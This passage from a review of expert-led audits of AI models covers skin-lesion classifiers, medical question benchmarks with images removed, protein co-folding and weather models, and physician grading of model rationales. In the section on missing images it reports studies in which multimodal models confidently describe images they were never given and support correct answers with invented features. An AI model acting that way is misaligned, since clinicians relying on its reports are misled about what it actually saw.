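| **Darker surrounding skin** | More malignant in clinical photographs | Worrying, whether it comes from skin tone or from lighting |

Every classifier used both sensible and doubtful features. The difference dermatologists noted most often was a darker lesion, which they saw in most pairs. Three classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, a standard sign of melanoma. The effect of darker surrounding skin was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generator does not always separate skin tone from lighting, so the audit could not establish which caused this effect.

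Colour was the only feature that the auditors could easily change without the generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded the outputs. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's average output by up to 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, and both changes were in the directions suggested by the generated images. There was no reliable way to change a feature such as pigment networks without changing others, so the findings about those features depend on the generator.

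Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, although others were more accurate. None of the five performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, which were not in their training data and included more skin tones and rarer conditions.

Scanoma made some wrong predictions for sensible reasons. It labelled one benign lesion malignant partly because the lesion was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it for the same reasons. Scanoma labelled another benign lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, a much less defensible reason.

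The audit could find only differences that dermatologists notice and can describe. A faint change might strongly affect a classifier without dermatologists noticing it, so how often they mentioned a feature is only a rough guide to its importance. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar method at Google, in which a panel from several disciplines interprets the generated images.

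### Answering questions about missing images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) made a more drastic change and deleted the image altogether. It tested six general-purpose models that accept both text and images, using multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. It also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models.

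| | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| **GPT-4o** | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

Random guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

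A further test suggests that GPT-5's extra 17.7 points came from clues in the answer options. Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily and reached 20.0% once all four had been replaced. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since a model that can use the picture can easily rule out irrelevant options. GPT-5 had apparently learned which diagnosis tends to be correct when it appears beside certain others, or had memorised some of the questions, many of which are public.

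Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the drop to brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 probably still used the new image in many cases, since 51.7% is well above chance.

When they read the models' explanations, they found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image, and some supported by images that the model had never received. They give examples but no rate. (Physicians' grading of written rationales, which does produce rates, comes in the next section.)

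*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models describe images they were never given. The researchers sent 200 questions about images to models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described the non-existent image more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90–100% of the time when the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, two models gave different answers, and a pathologist who read either one alone would have found nothing wrong with it. GPT-5 answered kidney and cited its filtering units and tubules, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited its branching fibres.

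#### Accuracy with and without the images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. They report that in all 24 pairings of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images or videos was greater than the gain from adding them. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of questions about microscope images (456 of 1,042) without seeing the images and 61.5% with them, a gain of 17.7 points.

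The comparison overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses as accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions. A model that guessed would score about 50%, and even perfect use of the images could add only 50 points. On the microscope questions, which have five options, guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 23.8 points above that without images, so its result holds after correcting for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's result does not fit the claim even without that correction. Later in the paper, Asadi and colleagues report that it answered 32.1% of the same questions correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The two parts of the paper may draw on different runs.

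Researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it did better than all the leading models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

#### How far the benchmarks are to blame

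Much of the evidence supports the objection that these results show flaws in the benchmarks rather than the models. Gu and colleagues had three clinicians rate each benchmark, and the clinicians considered most JAMA questions answerable from the text. They agreed closely on which benchmarks this was true of, with a kappa of 0.90. GPT-5 lost only 3.7 points on JAMA without the images, and a physician who could diagnose the patient from the case history might not lose many either. The small model's higher score on ReXVQA likewise shows that training on 100,000 similar questions makes it possible to infer answers from the wording, but it does not show that the leading models used the same clues. The leading models clearly use images to some extent, since GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 66.3% with images on the questions that needed them.

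Developers often screen a benchmark for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower under that instruction than when the researchers left the image out without comment, so this screening misses some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. Doing this for three models removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

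This method also deletes good questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, even if the text contains no clue. The remaining questions may also be those in which the text points to a wrong answer, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below chance, on the remaining microscope questions. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

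Flaws in a benchmark can explain why a model picks the right option without an image, but not why it describes an image it wasn't given. The benchmark prompts required the models to choose an answer, but the models also invented images in the 200-question test, which had no such requirement. If a scan failed to upload in a hospital and the system returned a confident report anyway, the consequences could be serious. The models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

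### Proteins with altered binding sites

When judging a skin lesion, experts may disagree about whether a feature is relevant. In physics and chemistry, established laws often imply what effect a change should have, and researchers can check that effect with a simulation.

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models predict the joint structure of a protein and the small molecule attached to it, called the ligand. In one standard test, AlphaFold3 placed about 81% of ligands within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tests whether the predictions of AlphaFold3 and three similar models change sensibly when the pocket no longer suits the ligand.

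Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the binding pocket help hold it. The researchers made three versions of the protein, replacing the 11 amino acids in contact with ATP each time. They used glycine, which is tiny and leaves nothing to hold ATP; phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; or, at each position, an amino acid very different from the original in size and polarity. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

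| Binding site | Probability of staying bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.61 | All place ATP in the pocket |
| **Glycine** | 0.42 | All keep ATP in much the same position |
| **Phenylalanine** | 0.00 | Some shift ATP, but two leave it entirely inside the pocket |
| **Opposite properties** | 0.00 | All keep ATP in the pocket |

The last two rows show clear failures, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine result is weaker evidence. Masters and colleagues expected the change to drive ATP out, but ATP stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation, so predicting that it would stay was not obviously wrong.

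They repeated the three changes with AlphaFold3 on 285 proteins and their ligands. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold3 had originally predicted correctly, it still placed the ligand in the same position after each kind of change. Its confidence score was little help in spotting these cases.

One possible reason is that most of these models search databases for related proteins and use the results as input. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects that search, so the model receives much the same information. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of these models correlates strongly with how similar a case is to their training data, which is consistent with this explanation.

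The models did respond to some changes. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose ligand one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in place. AlphaFold3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket. Chai-1, another of the four models, moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers describe as the expected response. But their own simulation suggests that this was too early, because the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two.

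### Disturbing a simulated atmosphere

AI weather models learn from reconstructions of decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, expected one of them, Pangu-Weather, to respond badly to a local disturbance, because nothing in its training prevented a change in one place from affecting the whole globe at once. Real disturbances spread at limited speeds.

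The researchers held the model at a steady average climate, added a disturbance in one region and watched it develop. In one test they created an area of low pressure about five kilometres up, with no wind around it. After an hour, air was moving towards the low at about five metres per second. Over the next five hours the wind turned until it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure, as the Earth's rotation would make it do. In another test, weak areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic faded, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air, a storm that had grown rapidly with the vapour present died out. This is the right response, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour, and the model produced it even though a completely dry atmosphere was nothing like its training data.

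All four of their tests gave this result, and Hakim and Masanam concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics. They compared the patterns by eye with published theory and observations, and did not run the same tests in a physics-based model. The results are strong evidence that the model does more than match familiar weather maps, but they do not show that its responses are the right size.

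Pangu-Weather did worse in a different test. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), researchers added strong random noise to the starting conditions. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into physically unrealistic states, while two other models, Aurora and SFNO, recovered realistic weather. Since the real atmosphere never contains noise like this, the failure is weaker evidence about the model's physics than a failure on a possible storm would be.

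Very small disturbances are a more natural test. In physics-based simulations, a tiny disturbance grows quickly in stormy areas and affects even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks, which is known as the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way. In some models, small disturbances did not grow rapidly at first. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise, so those models would have passed a test that measured only the speed of growth for the wrong reason.

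Much of the work in an audit is therefore choosing what to test. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, point out that a model can satisfy every physical law it is tested on and still move heat or air incorrectly, because many kinds of behaviour satisfy the same few laws. They have experts choose physically meaningful quantities, such as the strength of large atmospheric waves, and then use past weather to find which of these predict later changes. In Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu, they found departures from the real relationships that did not show up in ordinary forecast errors.

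Building known equations into a model may help it handle conditions unlike those in its training data. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for air motion with neural networks. They raised the sea surface temperature in the model by up to 4°C, well beyond the usual year-to-year variation in its training data. Average temperature and rainfall responded much as they do in physics-based climate models, but warming high in the atmosphere differed.

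Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, measured how well four weather models had learned the physical link between temperature and wind. Warm air expands, so temperature affects the pressure pattern, which drives the wind. They let the models run for 30 days, by which time the forecasts no longer matched the real weather. For another 30 days, they replaced each model's temperatures with the recorded ones every six hours and let the model predict the winds. If a model has learned the link, its winds should move closer to the recorded winds. The error in the east–west wind fell by 42% in Prithvi WxC, 39% in Aurora and 18% in FourCastNet V2. GraphCast's winds improved by about 15% at the northern latitudes tested but got worse in the tropics. When the researchers corrected its temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere,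 its winds near the South Pole reached almost 1,900 metres per second, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving the top 11 levels uncorrected prevented this.

Aurora's winds improved most near the equator, by about 52%. A meteorologist could easily have taken that for an error, because the usual balance between pressure and wind breaks down there. Experts had disagreed for decades about whether temperatures could determine tropical winds. A 1969 simulation suggested that they could, while one from 2000 suggested that this would require unrealistically accurate temperatures. Diggikar and colleagues could score Aurora without settling the dispute, because they compared its winds with recorded winds.

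## Experts grade the answer and the reasons separately

When a language model writes a rationale, experts can mark the answer against a reference, mark the rationale separately, and count how often a correct answer comes with a faulty reason. Such grading is still unusual in medicine. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, note that most work on medical language models examines the conclusion but not how the model reached it.

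These grades show whether a rationale is medically right, not whether it is faithful.

### GPT-4V on 207 image questions

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images as well as text. They gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and collected its responses in October 2023 and March 2024. They prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer, with a separate heading for each part.

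Nine physicians took part, each covering a different specialty. They first answered the questions in their own field, once from memory and once with references such as internet searches. Then they read the journal's official answer and explanation and graded each part of GPT-4V's rationale as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, which was not significantly different from GPT-4V's score, and 95.2% with references. Of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers, 60 had a flaw in at least one part of the rationale.

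| Part of the rationale | Correct answers with a flaw here | Kappa between two graders |
|---|---|---|
| **Image description** | 46 (27.2%) | 0.47 |
| **Recalled knowledge** | 15 (8.9%) | 0.56 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 21 (12.4%) | 0.70 |
| **Any part** | 60 (35.5%) | |

The separate counts add up to more than 60 because some rationales were flawed in several places. GPT-4V gave a correct answer and a flawless rationale on 109 of the 207 questions (53%). In one flawed case, it correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease process. In another, it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, a condition that shares a key sign but has a very different cause.

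### What the 35.5% depends on

The figure includes "partly correct" grades as flaws. The guidelines allowed that grade for an image description that missed minor details with little effect on the overall interpretation, so some of the 60 flaws may be trivial. A stricter definition can change such a rate greatly, as it did in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*.

The guidelines also tied the grade for reasoning to the answer. They described "incorrect" reasoning as leading to an incorrect conclusion, so a physician who followed the wording could hardly give that grade to reasoning that reached a correct one. Physicians may therefore have graded some seriously flawed reasoning as "partly correct" because the answer was correct.

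The official explanation helped the physicians check what was in the image, but it may also have biased them. A grader who knows the answer may be lenient with an argument that reaches it, or mark down a valid argument because it differs from the official explanation.

Most questions had only one grader. To measure agreement, Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade the 34 internal medicine questions, and they calculated kappa:

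kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.47 means the two physicians' agreement exceeded chance by slightly less than half of the maximum possible amount. They agreed least on image descriptions, where most of the flaws were. Other physicians might have found a similar number of flaws but in different rationales.

Jin and colleagues also did not grade the physicians' own reasons, so there is no human comparison, and nobody knows how many of the physicians' correct answers were based on a misread image.

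#### Did better physicians find more flaws?

Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917 (1 would mean identical rankings). Jin and colleagues suggest that the ability to find flawed rationales may be related to the ability to answer the questions. This is plausible because a physician who misreads an image will struggle to notice that the model has misread it too. If so, the weaker physicians missed flaws even when they had the official explanation, and the real rate is higher than 35.5%.

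Chance would rarely produce such a strong correlation, even with only nine pairs of numbers. But each specialty had its own physician and questions, so the effect of the grader cannot be separated from that of the material. Some specialties may have images that are easy for a trained physician but hard for GPT-4V, which would raise both the physician's score and the number of real flaws. Careful people may also answer better and grade more strictly, regardless of how much they know. To separate the grader's effect from the material's, researchers would need several physicians of differing ability to grade the same rationales.

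### What graders are allowed to see

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), two physicians read 100 rationales that GPT-4 had written for diagnosis questions adapted from the US medical licensing exam. They did not see the question, the reference answer or whether GPT-4 had been right. This was meant to imitate a doctor who reads a model's account of a patient without having examined the patient. The physicians found false logic in 18% of the rationales for correct answers and 65% of those for incorrect answers.

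These rates show how useful such a check would be. With this type of prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of the full set of questions correctly. If it was equally accurate on the 100 questions the physicians read, the numbers would be roughly as follows.

| | No error found | Error found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| **Answer wrong** | 8 | 14 | 22 |

A doctor who found no error in the rationale could be about 89% confident in the answer (64 of 72), up from 78%. Finding an error would lower that confidence to 50%, because half of the flawed rationales would belong to correct answers. The 18% figure is slightly doubtful, because Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.11 errors per correct answer, and the average would be at least 0.18 if 18% of those rationales contained an error.

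Graders who don't see the question can't be influenced by knowing the right answer, but they also can't tell when the model has invented a symptom or left one out. The most common flaw Jin and colleagues found was the equivalent mistake with images, describing the image incorrectly.

Savage and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the rationales were faithful. They prompted GPT-4 to reason in five styles, including listing possible diagnoses and updating probabilities, and its accuracy stayed between 72% and 78%. One explanation they suggest is that GPT-4 presented its answers in the requested style without using that reasoning to reach them.

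#### Comparing a model's explanation with an expert's

In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4V's explanations with ones that physicians had written for a commercial question bank. The graders were a doctor, a nurse and a medical student. They did not know who had written each explanation or whether GPT-4V's answer was correct. For the 95 questions GPT-4V got right, the graders preferred the physician's explanation 19 times and GPT-4V's 15 times, and had no preference 61 times. For the 55 it got wrong, they preferred the physician's explanation 47 times and never preferred GPT-4V's.

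The blinding was probably incomplete for wrong answers, because experts could tell that at least one explanation was mistaken when the two supported different answers. The near tie on correct answers is compatible with Jin and colleagues' results, which look worse for GPT-4V, because an explanation can contain a small error and still be as useful overall as the expert's. Yang and colleagues searched for specific errors only in the explanations of wrong answers, so their study provides no rate to compare with the 35.5%.

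In those 55 explanations, the graders found a misread image 42 times, a faulty inference 25 times and invented text 10 times. When Yang and colleagues added a hint written by an expert, usually a short description of the image, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 63% to 86%, which supports the graders' view that images were the main problem. But the hints were designed to lead students to the answer, so they may have helped in other ways too.

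Another way to stop the answer from influencing the grade is to compare only rationales that reach the same correct answer. *MedGuideX* (2026) did this for a small model trained on clinical guidelines. Physicians who didn't know which model was which compared its reasoning with GPT-5's on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The developers report that the physicians saw an improvement in reasoning that accuracy alone did not show. This design can show which rationale physicians prefer, but not how often either model is right for a bad reason.

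### Wrong answers with partly right reasons

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, examined the chain of thought of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The model answered 93 of 100 medical exam questions correctly, and a clinician analysed the seven errors. In four, the model identified the condition but chose the wrong treatment. For a patient with a blocked artery in the leg, for example, it recommended surgery but skipped the immediate step of giving heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing.

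In another case, involving a newborn vomiting bile, the model reached the right answer in its chain of thought but then output a different one. A doctor who could read the reasoning might have caught this mistake. Such texts are also hard to classify. Moëll and colleagues describe this case both as correct reasoning followed by a wrong output and as an example of anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to a first impression.

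The chains of thought behind wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for correct ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest treating a chain of less than 5,000 characters as a sign that the answer is reliable. Seven errors are weak evidence for this cutoff, and hard questions may produce both longer chains and more mistakes. Length also doesn't show whether the reasons for a correct answer are sound. Moëll and colleagues judged the reasoning behind the correct answers to be sound, but they illustrate this with examples and do not report a grade for each of the 93.

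### The R-IDEA rubric

Many recent studies grade clinical reasoning with the Revised-IDEA rubric, or R-IDEA. Schaye, Miller and colleagues published it in 2021, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, to give trainee doctors feedback on the notes they write when admitting patients to hospital. The rubric has four parts and a maximum score of 10 points.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
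|---|---|---|
| **Interpretive summary** | 0–4 | One point each for the main risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and the use of precise medical terms |
| **Differential diagnosis** | 0–2 | A list of possible diagnoses; full points if the note states it explicitly and ranks it |
| **Explanation of the leading diagnosis** | 0–2 | One point for one supporting finding, two for two or more |
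| **Alternatives explained** | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative diagnosis |

Four physicians set the threshold for high-quality reasoning at 6 points, based on the scores of 252 real notes and their own views on acceptable scores and failure rates. Only 53% of those notes reached it. Graders agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The rubric measures whether a note displays reasoning. Schaye and colleagues did not have the patients' full records, so they did not check whether the reasoning was accurate, although they expected supervisors to do so in practice. For example, a note about a 70-year-old smoker with three days of fever and a worsening cough might rank pneumonia first and heart failure second, with two findings to support each. It could score 10 out of 10 even if the patient turned out to have lung cancer.

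#### Near-perfect scores

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, used R-IDEA to grade o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model worked through 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, producing 80 responses. Two physicians graded the responses and gave the same score to 79 of them. The model got full marks on 78, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for fully qualified physicians and 16 for doctors in training. The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from an earlier study of the same cases.

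The prompt asked o1-preview for a summary, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, all of which raise an R-IDEA score. The model had less of an advantage when the researchers checked the content. At the first stage of each case, they counted how many of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were on the model's list. The median share was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of doctors.

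The same paper includes a blinded comparison of diagnoses for 79 real emergency patients. Two physicians graded lists of diagnoses from two other physicians and two models without knowing the source. Asked whether a list came from a person or an AI, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time, so the blinding worked. The newer model, o1, gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 65.8% of patients on arrival, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two physicians being graded. This is strong evidence about the diagnoses, but the graders did not grade the reasons for them.

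#### Good reasoning about too little evidence

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request test results one at a time over three rounds. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scoring against a haematologist's. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Yet 91.1% of 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 of the models reached the threshold of 6 points on an adapted R-IDEA.

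The models' requests for information help explain the difference. They obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when genetic results often determined the exact diagnosis and treatment. R-IDEA gives full points for two findings that support the leading diagnosis and deducts none for failing to request a decisive test.

The two figures are also on different scales, since the threshold comes from trainees' notes and the accuracy score required precise cancer subtypes. The paper's abstract describes R-IDEA scores as decorrelated from accuracy, but the correlation in its results is 0.56 across the 17 models. Models with better-scoring traces tended to be more accurate, so the rubric is useful for ranking models, but a high score does not show that a particular answer is right.

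*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also found that models are better at the conclusion than at the steps before it. The 21 models it tested on 29 cases were weakest at listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests, and generally stronger on the final diagnosis.

### High ratings and missing intuition

Some experts rate a model's reasoning highly and still object to it. In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) asked five Austrian physiotherapists to grade three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) on five cases of low-back pain. The median rating was 8 or 9 out of 10 for every model on every task and quality, including correctness.

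In written comments, the same physiotherapists called the reasoning checklist-like and said it lacked intuition, the "gut feeling" a practitioner uses to decide which possibility to pursue first. They also said the models settled on a hypothesis too early and did not consider the patient's fears and goals enough.

Some of these comments describe real errors. For instance, a physiotherapist who does not prioritise warning signs of serious disease could miss a tumour pressing on the nerves, which caused the pain in one of the five cases. But the complaint about intuition is mostly about expert alignment. The researchers had asked how the model's steps differed from the physiotherapists' own, and a different route to a diagnosis is not necessarily worse. The models had also written step-by-step summaries on request, a format unlikely to show intuition.

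The numerical ratings are hard to interpret because the physiotherapists hardly agreed on which outputs were better. The intraclass correlation was 0.12 overall and 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, the main measure. Knauer and colleagues conclude that the raters struggled to apply consistent criteria. The outputs may instead have all been about equally good. The intraclass correlation compares the differences between outputs with the disagreement between raters, so it can be close to zero when the outputs differ little. Similarly, in a study by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians agreed on 86% of cases when grading o1-preview's choice of tests, but kappa was only 0.28 because nearly all the choices received the top mark.

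### More recent models on difficult cases

The 35.5% figure is for a 2023 model and should not be applied to current ones. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven newer products, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics and nearly all with X-rays or other images. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 responses, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. On multiple-choice questions, a response failed if it misread the image, even if it chose the right option.

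Only 47 responses (21%) passed. The researchers chose only cases with a feature they expected to mislead a model, so this rate does not estimate how often the systems fail in everyday use. They did not give the cases to physicians for comparison. The panel checked grades that the surgeon had already given, which is a weaker test than grading from scratch. The benchmark comes from a company, FutrBridge, and its creators may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private, so they have a commercial interest in a test that leading models fail.

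In one case, the researchers paired an image with a patient history that contradicted it. All seven systems chose the right option, but three failed on their reasoning because they had interpreted the image to fit the false history or had not analysed it independently. This 43% failure rate comes from a single case designed to cause the mistake, so it cannot show whether the problem has become more or less common since GPT-4V.

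The researchers also presented six of the cases both with and without answer options. In 16 of 42 comparisons, the same system passed in one format and failed in the other. The researchers attribute this to the format. A list of options can point a system to a diagnosis it would have missed, and without the list, a system can pass by mentioning every reasonable possibility. But each system answered each version only once, and some systems gave different answers to the same question on different days, so some of the 16 changes may have nothing to do with the format.

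## Benchmarks built on experts' own standards

Grading rationales individually takes a lot of expert time. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) timed medical experts as they graded rationales for 500 questions. The grading took about 62 hours, or seven minutes per rationale. At that pace, one person would need more than 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to grade six models with four kinds of prompt on 700 cases, and every new model would add more hours.

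Experts can instead specify once what a good explanation in their field contains, and a program or a language model can then apply that standard to every new explanation. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) did this for feature attribution and found that popular methods aligned poorly with the experts' standards. T-FIX, a successor first released in 2025, extends the idea to explanations in words and scores their alignment with expert standards from 0 to 1.

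### How T-FIX scores an explanation

T-FIX has seven tasks, with 100 cases each.

| Task | What the model predicts | One of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Mass maps** | How much matter a simulated universe contains and how clumpy it is, from a map | Large, frequent empty regions suggest less matter |
| **Supernovae** | Which of 14 types an object in the sky belongs to, from its changing brightness | Many supernovae brighten quickly and fade slowly |
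| **Politeness** | How polite a message between Wikipedia editors is, from 1 to 5 | "I think" and "maybe" soften a statement |
| **Emotion** | Which of 28 labels fits a Reddit comment | "Phew" signals relief |
| **Gallbladder surgery** | Where it is safe to cut, from a camera image | Only two structures should be visible entering the gallbladder |
| **Cardiac arrest** | Whether an arrest is likely within five minutes, from a heart trace and patient details | A sudden drop in heart rate is a warning sign |
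| **Sepsis** | Whether sepsis is likely within 12 hours, from emergency department records | Two or more signs of inflammation throughout the body |

OpenAI's o3 drafted the criteria from published literature. Experts in each field then reviewed the drafts in at least two rounds, and criteria were changed, removed or replaced until the experts agreed on the list. The developers acknowledge that only a few experts checked the criteria for each field. Reviewers can also easily overlook what a draft leaves out, so the lists may have gaps that experts writing from scratch would have avoided.

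Some standards are also hard to write down. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found that experts evaluating proposals differed from each other, relied partly on unstated criteria and changed their judgments over time. Giving a language model explicit criteria did not always bring its judgments closer to the experts'. Standards for politeness are probably harder to write down than standards for the brightness of a supernova.

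GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, applies the criteria in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into claims that each express one idea.
2. It drops claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It scores each group 1 if the claims fully match the criterion, 0.5 if they partly match it and 0 if they do not.

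Each claim then receives the highest score of any group it belongs to, and the explanation's score is the average:

T-FIX score = sum of the claims' scores / number of claims remaining after step 2

In an invented example, a patient's record shows an age of 72, a temperature of 38.6°C, a heart rate of 104 and a high platelet count. Nobody has measured lactate, which often rises in severe sepsis. A model predicts sepsis and gives an explanation with five claims.

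| Claim | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **The temperature is 38.6°C** | Two or more signs of inflammation | 1 |
| **The heart rate is 104** | Two or more signs of inflammation | 1 |
| **The patient is elderly** | Aged 65 or over | 0.5 |
| **The high platelet count shows organ damage** | New organ dysfunction | 0 |
| **Lactate is raised** | None, because the record does not support the claim | Dropped |

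The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. Temperature and heart rate meet the first criterion only together. The claim about age scores 0.5 because it is vague, and the platelet claim scores 0 because the sign of organ dysfunction is a low count. An early version of T-FIX scored every claim separately, but experts objected, so the developers added a step that groups claims such as those about temperature and heart rate.

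The formula doesn't penalize invented claims or omissions. Because the invented lactate reading is dropped, the score is the same as if the explanation had never mentioned it. An explanation with only the first two claims would score 1, despite leaving out the others.

### Expert alignment and accuracy in six models

In January 2026 the developers tested GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used four prompting styles: a plain request for an explanation, step-by-step reasoning, self-questioning, and breaking the task into smaller questions. Each task therefore has 24 average scores, one for each combination of model and prompting style.

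| Task | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| **Mass maps** | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| **Supernovae** | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| **Politeness** | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| **Emotion** | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| **Gallbladder surgery** | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| **Cardiac arrest** | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| **Sepsis** | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The narrower ranges in the developers' written summary, 0.63–0.91 for cosmology and psychology and 0.22–0.68 for medicine, do not match their results. No model was best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score for sepsis but did poorly on cardiac arrest, where Claude Opus 4.5 was best. The more elaborate prompts did not reliably help.

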